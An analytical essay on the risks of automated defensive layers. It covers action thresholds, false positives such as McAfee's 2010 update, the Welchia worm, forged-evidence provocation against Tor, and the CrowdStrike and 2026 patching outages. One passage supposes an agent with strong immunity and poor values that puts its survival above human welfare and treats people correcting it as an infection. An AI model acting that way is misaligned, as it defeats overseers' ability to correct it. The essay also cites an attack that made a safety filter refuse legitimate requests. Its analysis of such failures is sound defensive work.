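Suppose that stopping a real threat averts a loss *L*, that hitting a harmless target costs *C*, and that *p* is the chance that a flagged target is hostile. On average, acting averts *pL* and costs (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

act when *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

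If missing a threat and hitting a harmless target are equally bad, the defender should act only when the target is more likely to be hostile than not. If missing a threat is 99 times as bad, a 1 per cent chance that the target is hostile is enough.

Banks face this choice with every card payment. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an example in which refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, plus the 2 per cent the bank would have earned. Refusing a fraudulent payment saves the whole amount and is worth another $20 because it may prevent further fraud. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4 per cent, even though the payment is very probably legitimate. For a $10 payment, the threshold is about 40 per cent.

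Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat someone who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing *B* with *L* and *H* with *C* gives the formula above.

In the illustration of a layer that watches a billion actions a day, a flagged action has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being hostile. Suppose that disconnecting a hostile agent averts $1 million of damage, and disconnecting a harmless one costs its operator $500. Disconnecting an agent is then worthwhile if the chance that it is hostile exceeds 500 ÷ 1,000,500, or about one in 2,000, so the layer should disconnect every agent it flags. Each day it would avert about $990 million of damage and cause about $500 million,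 a net gain of about $490 million, even though about 999 of every 1,000 agents it disconnected would be harmless.

The total doesn't show that the operators of harmless agents bear the $500 million, while the benefit goes to the attackers' intended victims, who may be different people. An owner who doesn't pay for wrongful disconnections but is blamed for missed attacks will be tempted to set *C* too low and act too often.

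The example also gives the layer only one response. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the medical threshold applies when no further test is available, whereas a defender can usually pause an agent and look more closely. Suppose that a one-minute pause costs a harmless agent's operator $5 and lets the layer avert $900,000 of the $1 million. Going from a pause to disconnection adds $495 to the cost of a mistake and averts only another $100,000, so it is worthwhile when

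*p* > 495 ÷ (495 + 100,000), or about one in 200.

At one in 1,000, the layer should pause flagged agents rather than disconnect them. Pausing them all would cost harmless operators about $5 million a day, compared with $500 million for disconnecting them, and would still avert about $890 million of damage.

### When many errors strike at once

The rule treats each target separately and adds up the harm. This works only if one mistake doesn't make the next one more harmful. If a defensive layer wrongly disconnects one hospital's records system, ambulances can go to another hospital. If it disconnects every hospital in the region, the ambulances have nowhere to go, and there won't be enough technicians to repair all the systems quickly.

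Suppose disconnecting a harmless agent costs $500 at first but $5,000 once a tenth of all agents are down, because too few are left to take over the work. The threshold then rises from about one in 2,000 to about one in 200, so an alarm with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right no longer justifies disconnection. A layer that kept using the $500 figure would still disconnect agents in response to such alarms.

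Errors also tend to happen together, because every machine runs a copy of the same software. In 2024, for example, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world. A detector that mistakes a common file for a virus will make the same mistake wherever that file exists, so a thousand alarms about one file are probably all right or all wrong. Gains and losses average out over many independent cases, but a single mistake repeated across machines can do more damage than the owner can recover from. A defender therefore needs a limit on the total harm it can do at one time, as well as a threshold for acting in each case.

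### Tolerance and autoimmunity in the body

The immune system also has to act quickly against intruders without harming the body. It relies partly on T cells, white blood cells with receptors that recognise foreign proteins. *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) explains that the body makes these receptors by a partly random genetic process, so some are very likely to fit the body's own proteins, of which there are roughly 100,000 kinds. Before T cells enter circulation, they pass through the thymus, an organ in the chest, where the body destroys those that react to its own proteins. This process, called negative selection, helps to produce immune tolerance, meaning that the immune system does not attack its own body.

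Tolerance sometimes fails, causing autoimmunity, in which the immune system attacks the body's own cells. In type 1 diabetes, for example, immune cells destroy the cells that make insulin. An immune reaction can also do harm when it has the right target but is excessive. In a cytokine storm, immune cells fighting an infection release so many signalling chemicals that the resulting inflammation injures organs and can kill. Better recognition of intruders would help with autoimmunity but not with a cytokine storm, because the infection is real. An AI defensive layer can fail in both ways too, so an accurate detector isn't enough to make it safe.

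### Negative selection in a computer

Forrest and colleagues turned negative selection into an algorithm that detects when a file has changed, for instance because a virus has infected it. In *Learning from the Immune System*, Somayaji calls this the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer system.

The program cuts the file into pieces of equal length, which together make up "self". It generates random strings of the same length and throws away any that match a piece of self. The remaining strings become detectors. From then on, the program keeps comparing the file with the detectors, and a match means that something has changed. In the paper's small example, the file is

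0010 1000 1001 0000 0100 0010 1001 0011

and the random strings are 0111, 1000, 0101 and 1001. The program discards 1000 and 1001, which both appear in the file, and keeps 0111 and 0101. If a virus later changes the last piece from 0011 to 0111, that piece matches a detector and the program raises an alarm.

Longer strings hardly ever match exactly, so the working version counts a match when two strings agree in enough neighbouring positions. With 32-bit strings and a required run of eight, two random strings match about 5 per cent of the time. The chance that *n* detectors all miss a randomly changed piece is about 0.95 to the power *n*. For 46 detectors that is 9 per cent, and in tests the miss rate ranged from 8.5 to 15.7 per cent. A larger file doesn't need more detectors, but finding them takes many more tries. The program had to try about 69 random strings to get 46 detectors for a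 file of eight pieces, and nearly 35,000 for a file of 128.

Each site makes its own random detectors, so a virus that gets past one site's set will probably meet a different set at the next. The same variety could limit autoimmune harm, because a bad detector at one site wouldn't exist at the others. Antivirus companies usually send every customer the same detection file, which is easier to maintain, but any mistake in it reaches every customer.

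The detectors can't raise a false alarm on the file as it was when the program made them. This helps only if the file was clean then and stays the same afterwards, and Forrest and colleagues say the method suits fairly stable data. It misses deletions, and a virus assembled from pieces of the original file could escape detection. It also can't distinguish a virus from a legitimate software update. That is tolerable in a program that only reports changes, but a defender that deleted every flagged file would delete legitimately updated files too.

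### Where the analogy fails

The body's own proteins change little compared with a company's computers, which may get new software every week and AI agents with new tasks every day. On a network, "self" is a list that somebody has to maintain, and anything new looks foreign until they add it, even if it is harmless.

The body can also tolerate losses that a society can't. It kills infected cells to save the rest and then grows replacements. The operators of the 999 harmless agents in the earlier example are not expendable in this way, and they may have contracts, customers and legal rights.

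An immune system and an AI defensive layer differ most in whose interests they serve. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes and depend on the same body to survive, so their interests rarely conflict. A defensive layer serves whoever sets its decision rule, but it can usually harm other parties too. A security vendor, the hospital that buys its software and the hospital's patients all want somewhat different things. A national layer would cover competing businesses, and both supporters and critics of the government. Somebody has to decide which parties the layer treats as self, and biology doesn't help with that decision.

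A defence built into an agent can still cause harm if the agent has the wrong aims. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with strong immunity and poor values might put its own survival above human welfare. Its immune system, working as designed, might then treat people who tried to correct the agent as an infection.

### Mistaken identity

On 21 April 2010 the security company McAfee sent customers an update to detect a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. On computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, McAfee's software mistook svchost.exe, a core Windows file, for the virus. *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* (Newton, 2010) reports Microsoft's warning that computers could crash, shut down or lose their network connection after the software quarantined the file.

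AFP's *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010) reported that a faulty McAfee update left machines at universities, hospitals and businesses restarting endlessly. An analyst visiting Intel's headquarters saw laptops crash all around him. eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* adds that the update affected the Kentucky state police, and that several emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without traumatic injuries. McAfee initially estimated that the error had hit less than half of one per cent of its customers.

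The threat was real, and McAfee said the virus attacks critical Windows files and buries itself deep in a computer's memory. This helps explain the mistake, since a detector for such a virus has to examine the files whose loss does the most damage. *C* is therefore highest where a mistake is easy to make. A company spokesperson said that day that the update had passed quality testing. An executive later blamed a recent change to the test environment for letting the faulty file out. Both statements could be true, since an update can pass a test that no longer checks the right thing.

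Quarantine is supposed to be reversible, but this one was hard to undo even though McAfee released a corrected update the same day. According to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, many organisations distributed updates with a management tool called ePolicyOrchestrator, which appears to have spread the bad file faster. The tool couldn't undo the damage because the affected machines had lost their network connection. AFP reported that hackers also targeted people looking for a fix, trying to lure them to websites that infected their machines.

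### Overreaction and provocation

Anthropic's first biology filters for Claude Fable 5 overreacted to a real threat by blocking almost everything in the field. The effect was mild because a weaker model usually answered the blocked requests. If a defensive layer disconnected a whole building because of one infected computer, people would have much less to fall back on. A better detector wouldn't prevent this, since the computer really is infected. The owner has to decide beforehand how severe a response each kind of threat can justify.

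Attackers can also exploit a defender's reactions to cause harm. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), a post on the Tor Project's blog, describes an October 2024 attack on Tor, a network of servers, many run by volunteers, that hides who is communicating with whom. The attacker sent packets of data with forged return addresses, so that Tor's servers, called relays, seemed to be probing strangers' computers for open connections. This triggered automated abuse complaints to the companies that host the relays, and some of those companies suspended or blocked relays that had done nothing wrong.

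The damage was small. A few relays went offline for a while, Tor's users noticed nothing, and investigators traced and shut down the source on 7 November, 18 days after the first complaints. However, one relay operator commented under the post that another relay had just been blocked. One of the operator's hosting companies had asked questions first, while another had closed the relay at once. The attacker didn't have to break into either company, and the harm the forged packets did depended largely on the companies' policies.

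Provocation undermines the threshold for acting because the attacker can forge evidence that makes a target look more likely to be hostile, and can choose a target whose disconnection would do unusual harm. The best protection is to require evidence that an outsider can't forge. A hosting company, for example, can check whether the suspicious packets really left the relay before suspending it. AI safeguards have the same weakness. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) describes an attack that made one safety filter refuse over 97 per cent of legitimate requests in a test.

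### Defenders that spread

In August 2003 Blaster, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched the month before. A week later somebody released Welchia, which got in through the same flaw and tried to repair the machine. InternetNews' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* describes how it deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. Welchia looked for more machines by sending pings, short messages that check whether a computer is there, and the pings swamped whole networks.

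Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that Welchia brought web services on 50,000 computers of the Navy-Marine Corps Intranet almost to a standstill. Blaster, the worm Welchia was meant to remove, had not harmed this network because the Navy's antivirus software already recognised it. In *Re: Urgent: Welchi/Nachi worm and ICMP*, Rowe (2003) reported that Welchia's pings had effectively stopped all traffic at Oakland University, on top of the effects of a power cut.

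A Symantec executive told InternetNews that Welchia was also preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. Bekker (2003), in *White Hat Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, notes that it made Windows 2000 machines unstable and weakened security by installing a file-transfer server on every machine it infected. Weaver (2003), in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, called reports from the Navy the "final nail in the coffin" for the idea of defensive worms.

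Unlike Welchia, an authorised defensive layer should have permission to enter machines and an owner who can stop it. But it could share a flaw that caused much of Welchia's harm. Each copy's checks for vulnerable neighbours were small and fairly sensible, but nobody had limited the total number of checks across all copies.

Caution also left the Navy vulnerable. It was still testing Microsoft's patch when Welchia arrived, because earlier patches had caused trouble. Captain Chris Christopher, a deputy director of the network, said that caution usually works out but sometimes carries a penalty, and wished the Navy had installed the patch two days earlier. Once the worm was inside, the Navy kept the network running while its staff and contractors removed it. A defensive layer set to isolate every infected machine would have disconnected thousands.

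Defenders can also trigger each other. In the Tor attack, automated complaints from one organisation led another to suspend a server. Two defensive layers could get into a worse loop, even if each followed its own rules correctly. One scans a network for infected agents, the other mistakes the scan for an attack and blocks it, and the first treats the lack of response as a sign that the network has been compromised. Defenders could use credentials to recognise one another, but attackers would then try to steal them, so each layer would also need a limit on how often it can respond.

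### What limits the harm, and what it costs in speed

The obvious precaution is to begin with actions the owner can undo. McAfee's quarantine shows that the means of undoing an action must survive the action. Before a layer isolates a machine, it should have a separate way to reach that machine and a saved copy of anything it will change. Restrictions can also expire. Shen and colleagues put an expiry date on the vaccines that agents share, and a suspension could likewise end after an hour unless somebody renews it. The drawback is that a slowed attacker can still do some damage, and a patient one can wait for the suspension to end.

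A cap on how much the layer may block at once limits the damage from simultaneous errors. An owner might let it isolate at most 1 per cent of an organisation's machines in an hour, and never a system and its backup at the same time. The copies on different machines then have to report what they have isolated before they isolate more, which takes time. The cap could be disastrous in a fast outbreak. Infections by the Blaster worm doubled about every nine minutes in its first few hours, a rate at which 1,000 infected machines become about 100,000 within an hour. Attackers could also provoke false alarms to exhaust the cap before the real attack. When the layer reaches the cap, it should therefore alert a person who can raise it, because simply stopping would help the attacker.

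Human approval is most useful for actions that affect many people or are hard to undo. It is also slow. A half-hour wait would let a worm spreading at Blaster's early rate grow tenfold, and the ALIGN chapter's target for its whole response is 30 seconds. Approval adds little protection if the approver sees hundreds of requests a day, nearly all about harmless targets, or has only the layer's own summary to judge by. A reasonable compromise is an automatic pause, followed by a human decision on anything more severe. The owner then has to decide what happens if nobody answers, on a weekend, for example. The pause should probably continue for a developer's own test run but lapse for a hospital.

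An appeal doesn't delay the action, because it comes afterward. In the Tor case, gus gave relay operators a template for replying to abuse complaints, but some operators still needed help to get their accounts back after the source of the attack had been shut down. An appeal has to reach someone who can reverse the decision. It also has to use a route that the decision hasn't cut off, since someone whose only computer has lost its connection can't fill in an online form.

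Compensation can do more than appeal by giving the owner a reason to estimate *C* honestly. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reports that McAfee offered to cover customers' repair costs. But paying for repairs covers only part of the harm from a mistake like this one, and it doesn't help a patient whom an emergency room turned away.

### The case for removing human approval

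Some companies sell automated defence that leaves no time for human approval. NVIDIA, for example, promises to quarantine agents within milliseconds. *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) argues that it is "time to take AI off the leash" because autonomous AI lets defenders detect and remediate threats at machine speed.

This argument has force, since an attack like the one on Hugging Face can spread while a defender waits. Human judgment doesn't always prevent mistakes, either. People were responsible for the test environment that let McAfee's faulty update through, and people at the Navy decided to keep testing a patch they needed.

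Still, the need for speed is a much better argument for automatic containment than for automatic remediation, which may involve deleting files or rewriting software. If the layer immediately pauses an agent and cuts its connections, the agent can usually do little more harm, so remediation can wait for a person in most cases.

The decision is harder when containment could itself do severe harm. With the controls of a power station, for example, both waiting and acting could be disastrous. The owner can make the decision easier by preparing a fallback in advance, such as manual controls that work without the network. A fallback lowers *C*, which makes quick isolation acceptable at a lower probability that the threat is real.

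### Measuring autoimmune harm

Shen and colleagues propose an Autoimmunity Rate, the share of harmless test actions that a vaccine blocks. Measuring it would at least make a defender's owner look for this kind of harm before releasing an update. Because the rate counts only harmless actions, it isn't affected by the rarity of real attacks, as precision is. But it has serious gaps as a safety test.

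As written, the formula counts only actions that the vaccine blocks. A vaccine can also quarantine an action, and one that quarantined every harmless action would score a perfect zero. The formula also gives every action the same weight. Suppose that McAfee had tested its update on 10,000 harmless files, and that it wrongly flagged only svchost.exe. The rate would have been 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of the strictest tolerance that Shen and colleagues call typical, and the update would have passed. A better measure would weight each action by the cost of stopping it:

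weighted rate = cost of the wrongful stops ÷ cost of stopping every harmless action tested

If losing svchost.exe does as much damage as losing the other 9,999 files together, the weighted rate is 50 per cent. Shen and colleagues already weight actions by sensitivity in a separate index of how often an agent uses its tools with authorisation, so weighting files by damage would fit their framework.

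The errors of separate vaccines can also add up. If an agent carries 20 vaccines and each wrongly blocks a different 1 per cent of harmless actions, together they block a fifth of what the agent should be able to do. Shen and colleagues require some combinations of vaccines to stay within the tolerance, but their main procedure tests each new candidate separately. An average error rate can be the same whether the errors are spread over a year or all happen in one morning, so an owner would want to know the maximum number of harmless targets the layer could hit within an hour.

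The 1 to 5 per cent tolerance has no derivation behind it, and the threshold for acting suggests one. With *b* for the base rate and *d* for the detection rate, a layer that acts on every alarm averts more than it costs when its false-positive rate *f* satisfies:

*f* < *bdL* ÷ ((1 − *b*)*C*)

If one action in a million is hostile and the layer detects 99 per cent of those, the earlier costs of $1 million and $500 imply a highest acceptable false-positive rate of about 0.2 per cent. At 1 per cent, the layer would cause about $5 billion of harm a day while preventing $990 million. The limit should be lower still for actions that cost more to stop, or where errors are likely to occur together.

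It is hard to measure how often the layer stops harmless agents after release, because nobody can see what a stopped agent would have done. An owner who assumes that every stopped agent was hostile will conclude that the layer makes no mistakes. To estimate the error rate, the owner can let a small random sample of flagged actions continue under close supervision and count how many turn out to be harmless. A bank can accept that risk for small card payments, but nobody should accept it for an order for a pathogen's DNA.

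## Updates and patches: how one fault reaches every machine

A defensive layer gets worse if nobody updates it, because both attacks and harmless activity change. Its owner has to keep sending it new detection rules, retrained models and fixes for its own software. The machines it protects also need patches, which close security flaws in ordinary programs. Administrators often test patches before installing them, but a security vendor may send detection rules straight to every customer, because a rule does little good if it arrives after the attack.

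The update channel can spread mistakes as fast as fixes, and it would spread sabotage just as fast if an attacker got control of it. McAfee's 2010 update did its damage through a false positive. CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 did even more damage, though it involved no decision about what was a threat.

### How CrowdStrike's update crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's security program, which the company calls a sensor, runs on customers' machines. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the sensor receives two kinds of update. Full releases contain program code and machine-learning models. Between releases, the company sends files of rules that describe suspicious behaviour. These files contain configuration data and no code, so CrowdStrike can change what the sensor looks for without changing its code. A component called the Content Interpreter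 reads the rules and compares them with what is happening on the machine.

In February 2024 the company released a sensor with a new template for rules about attacks on named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 fields that a rule could test, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

The mismatch did no harm for five months because the tests and the first rules that customers received all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never needed the missing value. The company's automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases. The template also passed a stress test.

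On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which checked for a specific value in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator had passed the file after comparing the rules with the template's definition, which listed 21 values. The sensor supplied only 20, but the validator could not detect the mismatch because it relied on the same incorrect definition as the rules.

On customers' machines, the interpreter then looked for the 21st item in a list of 20 and read whatever lay beyond the end of the list. This part of the interpreter lacked a bounds check, which would have compared the requested position with the list's length and stopped the read. In an ordinary program, such an error usually closes only that program. But the sensor ran partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and Windows stops the whole machine when kernel code reads invalid memory.

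Security companies have good reason to want kernel access, which lets a sensor see every program start and file change and block any of them. CrowdStrike's sensor also loads early in start-up so that it is running before any malware. Loading early made recovery harder, because many machines crashed again on restarting before they could fetch a corrected file. Technicians had to start them in a restricted mode and delete the bad file by hand.

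The file was live for 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they included many that airlines, hospitals and banks depended on. CrowdStrike reports that about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the file was withdrawn.

### What CrowdStrike changed

Several of the company's fixes address this fault. It added the missing bounds check on 25 July, and its build tools now compare the number of fields in a template with the number of values the sensor supplies. Automated tests try a non-wildcard value in every field. The company also tests each new rule before release. Previously, it stress-tested a template with one sample rule and relied on the validator for later ones.

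CrowdStrike's most useful change was to introduce staged rollout for its rules, which would also help against faults that nobody has thought of. A new rule goes to a small share of machines first, and each group runs it for a while before the next group gets it. The company withdraws the rule if it causes crashes, slowdowns or a jump in false positives. If the July file had gone to only 1 per cent of the machines it crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. Customers also gained more control over where and when they receive new rules.

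Microsoft's certification programme tests each release of the sensor with the rule files current at the time, but later files reach the certified sensor without going through the programme. An AI defensive layer would have the same problem, since a test in March wouldn't cover the rules and models it received in April.

Automation may also increase the number of updates. If AI agents like CrowdStrike's write ten times as many rules, and each rule has the same small chance of a serious fault, there will be about ten times as many serious faults. Validation would have to improve just to keep the risk the same.

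### The patch load in 2026

AI has already increased the number of patches. On 13 October 2026 Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 security flaws, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year. It credits large language models with finding so many. Krebs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that September's update, with nearly 1,000 fixes, was already about ten times the normal size. A year earlier the monthly figure was about 170, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*.

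Other companies' software has the same problem. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's count of newly disclosed flaws across the industry rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed. Anthropic also uses Mythos in Project Glasswing, its programme for helping defenders find flaws in their own software.

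More fixes mean more chances to break something. If, for illustration, each fix had a 1 in 10,000 chance of disrupting an important system, a batch of 170 would have about a 2 per cent chance of causing at least one disruption, and a batch of 1,400 about 13 per cent. If testers also spend less time on each fix because there are so many, each one becomes more likely to cause a disruption.

Attackers exploit few of these flaws. Krebs reports that Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 by mid-October, while only 26 Microsoft flaws had been added that year to the US government's list of those known to be under attack. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra advises patching those 26 first. That is sensible, but a flaw is listed only after somebody has exploited it, so an administrator can't use the list to predict which of this month's 1,400 will be exploited next.

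### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, air travel, Apple's services, several large banks and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency. Many people blamed patches that had been rushed out to fix flaws found by AI. The evidence that patching was a cause is good for the NSA and weaker for the banks. For Microsoft, the evidence points to a different cause.

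Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave the clearest official account. *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (Price and Claman, 2026) reports that he blamed security patches that followed the discovery of a flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes him as saying that some systems did "not come back up when you patch them as expected". The network that NSA staff use for classified messages was disrupted for three days, and the agency closed its headquarters to most employees on the first evening.

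The NSA was vaguer. Ventura (2026), in *NSA's Classified Network Was Disrupted. What Does That Mean for National Security?*, reports that the agency used the phrase "temporary degradation", and EconoTimes' *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026) adds that it mentioned scheduled maintenance but not PHP. Patching is a form of maintenance, so the accounts don't conflict. Several sources in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* also blamed the PHP patches. Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, reported that it was still unknown whether a person or an AI had found the flaw.

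The claim about banks comes mainly from anonymous sources. Stanciuc relays a report in The Washington Sun, in which three people familiar with private talks said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws found by AI. Stanciuc's outlet had not verified the report. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, separately told Forlini that botched patching was linked to the banking outages. This supports the claim somewhat, but Warner's office may have heard it in the same talks. Neither account names a patch or quotes a bank. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) treats the Sun's report as an admission, which is too strong.

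Microsoft's outage fits this pattern least well. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden defect in Windows that existed only in the configuration used by Exchange Online, the company's email service. On 12 November planned maintenance had reduced the number of gateway servers, which handle connections to the service. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, then moved to the same gateways while North American use was at its daily peak. The service should have coped with this combination, but the defect made servers stop responding under the load. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026), more than 80 per cent of the affected gateways failed.

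A faulty update was to blame here too, but it dated from July and hadn't been rushed out that week. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage reached 74 countries, and *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) notes that a system for containing such failures also failed. The affected services included Microsoft Defender, which customers use to detect attacks, and Intune, which they use to manage their machines, so some customers will have lost part of their defence along with their email.

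Administration officials said the outages were unconnected. Stanciuc notes that most of the affected organisations blamed upgrades that had gone wrong, but many upgrades have nothing to do with security. The November outages support the claim that hurried patching can take down an important network, as it probably did at the NSA, but nobody has shown that AI-found flaws caused the whole series.

People in the industry also disagree about what the outages mean. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that AI can find a flaw in seconds without knowing what else a fix will break, and that the person who approves the fix often can't tell either. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considers the disruption a necessary phase. He compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs and expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as organisations fix old flaws.

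He may turn out to be right about the peak, but Microsoft's monthly total was still rising in October. The bridge comparison is also a little generous, because drivers usually get a warning before a planned closure, while the banks' customers found out when they tried to reach their money.

### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

Administrators hurry to install updates because attackers exploit newly published flaws quickly. The security company CrowdSec collects reports of attacks from 500,000 servers. Its *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 flaws that attackers exploited between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attacks began within a day of publication for 36 per cent of the flaws, in days 2 to 7 for 27 per cent, and in days 8 to 30 for 22 per cent.

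Other companies' figures are similar or worse. Data from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026 show that 71 per cent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure, compared with CrowdSec's 63 per cent (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Rapid7 also found that attackers exploited serious flaws within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). CrowdStrike found that when working attack code had been published, attackers used 91 per cent of the exploited flaws within 48 hours, and the fastest took 35 minutes (Cerrudo, 2026, *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*).

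These companies all sell protection against such attacks, and they count only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploit. Even when attackers exploit a flaw somewhere in the world within a day, they may not attack a particular hospital that day. Still, the figures from different companies all point to a dangerous first week.

A patch can help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program reveals what was wrong. Google's researchers told Greig that hackers are getting better at using AI for this. They counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They attributed the increase more to faster attacks on dangerous flaws, many of which already had patches, than to a surge in new zero-days. When a patch is released in stages, attackers can therefore use the first group's copies to work out how to attack everyone who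 is still waiting.

Most organisations, however, take far longer to patch than any staged release would require. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to exploit. A one-day trial would lengthen that by about 1 per cent, so speed is a weak argument for skipping it. Most of the delay probably comes from backlogs and old systems that are hard to change.

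### Adding up the two costs

Releasing an update quickly risks spreading a fault, and releasing it slowly leaves machines open to attack. The best schedule is the one with the lowest total:

expected cost = *q* × *M* × *C* + *e* × *D* × *H* × *L*

The first half is the damage from a faulty update, where *q* is the chance that the update is faulty, *M* is the average number of machines a fault breaks before the owner halts the release, and *C* is the cost of each broken machine. The second half is the damage from attacks while machines wait, where *e* is the chance that attackers exploit the flaw, *D* is the average number of days they can do so before the remaining machines get the patch, *H* is the number of machines they hit each day, and *L* is the loss on each.

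Suppose an owner has a million machines and a patch with a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing them, at a cost of $1,000 per machine. Attackers who exploit the flaw it fixes hit 1,000 unpatched machines a day, causing a $10,000 loss on each. The owner can patch every machine at once, or patch 1 per cent, wait, and then patch the rest. Assume that waiting an hour reveals 80 per cent of faults, a day 90 per cent, a week 95 per cent and 30 days 98 per cent. The remaining faults stay hidden during the trial and break every machine later.

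With a one-day wait, for example, nine in ten faults break only the first 10,000 machines, and one in ten breaks all one million. A fault therefore breaks 109,000 machines on average, so faulty updates cost 0.001 × 109,000 × $1,000, or $109,000 per release.

The risk of delaying a patch depends on the flaw. For an ordinary flaw, we can estimate the chance of exploitation at 1 in 150, roughly the ratio of Microsoft's 26 known exploited flaws to its 4,000 fixes, and use CrowdSec's figures for the timing. For a flaw attackers are already exploiting, the chance is 1, so the risk from each day of delay isn't scaled down.

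| Wait after the first 1 per cent | Cost of faulty updates | Total cost, ordinary flaw | Total cost, flaw already under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One hour | $208,000 | $208,000 | $625,000 |
| One day | $109,000 | $121,000 | $10.1 million |
| One week | $60,000 | $270,000 | $70.1 million |
| 30 days | $30,000 | $1.4 million | $300 million |

For an ordinary flaw, a day is the best of these waits, and 30 days is worse than no trial. For a flaw under attack, a day is far too long, but an hour is still better than immediate release. The owner would prefer an hour to a day for any flaw with more than about a 1 in 18 chance of being exploited.

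The case for a one-hour trial depends on faults showing up quickly. CrowdStrike's fault did, because a machine crashed the next time Windows reported the kind of activity the new rule covered. If an hour revealed only a third of faults, the trial would do more harm than immediate release when the update fixes a flaw already under attack. A fast worm could also do most of its damage within the hour, and the assumption of a constant 1,000 machines a day would then be badly wrong.

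The table also leaves out the extra harm per machine when many fail together. Suppose each broken machine costs $10,000 if they all fail. For a flaw under attack, immediate release then costs $10 million on average, a one-hour trial about $2.4 million and a one-day trial about $11 million. Counting this extra harm strengthens the case for a short trial and, in this example, brings the cost of a one-day trial close to that of immediate release.

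New detection rules involve a similar choice. Machines without a new rule have the same protection as the day before, but they may miss an attack that the rule would have caught. If most new rules improve protection only slightly, delaying them a few hours for a trial adds little risk. CrowdStrike treated its July rules as urgent by default because its delivery system sent every rule to everyone, whether or not an attack was under way.

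### Faults that get through a staged rollout

A trial can only reveal faults that appear on the trial machines while it lasts. The defect in Microsoft's July update appeared only under an unusual configuration and an unusual load, which came together about four months later, in November, when there was no rollout to halt. A July trial on ordinary Windows machines would not have found the defect, because those machines didn't have it.

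CrowdStrike's mismatch also stayed hidden for months after the February release, until a new rule triggered the failure. A staged release of that rule would have caught the problem. Staged rollout works best when the update itself triggers the failure. For faults that depend on later conditions, the owner needs tests under heavy load, spare capacity and a quick way to return to an older version.

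The choice of trial machines matters too. Suppose a fault affects only 100 of the million machines, all controllers in hospital laboratories. A random 1 per cent sample has about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Even if it does, a single crash among 10,000 machines may look like bad luck. The owner could deliberately include some of every important kind of machine, but hospitals have good reasons not to volunteer for the first group.

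Updates to AI models are harder to judge than updates to rules, because a bad model may not crash anything. It might block slightly more harmless work or miss a new kind of attack, and nobody would notice the missed attack in a trial unless someone deliberately attacked the trial machines.

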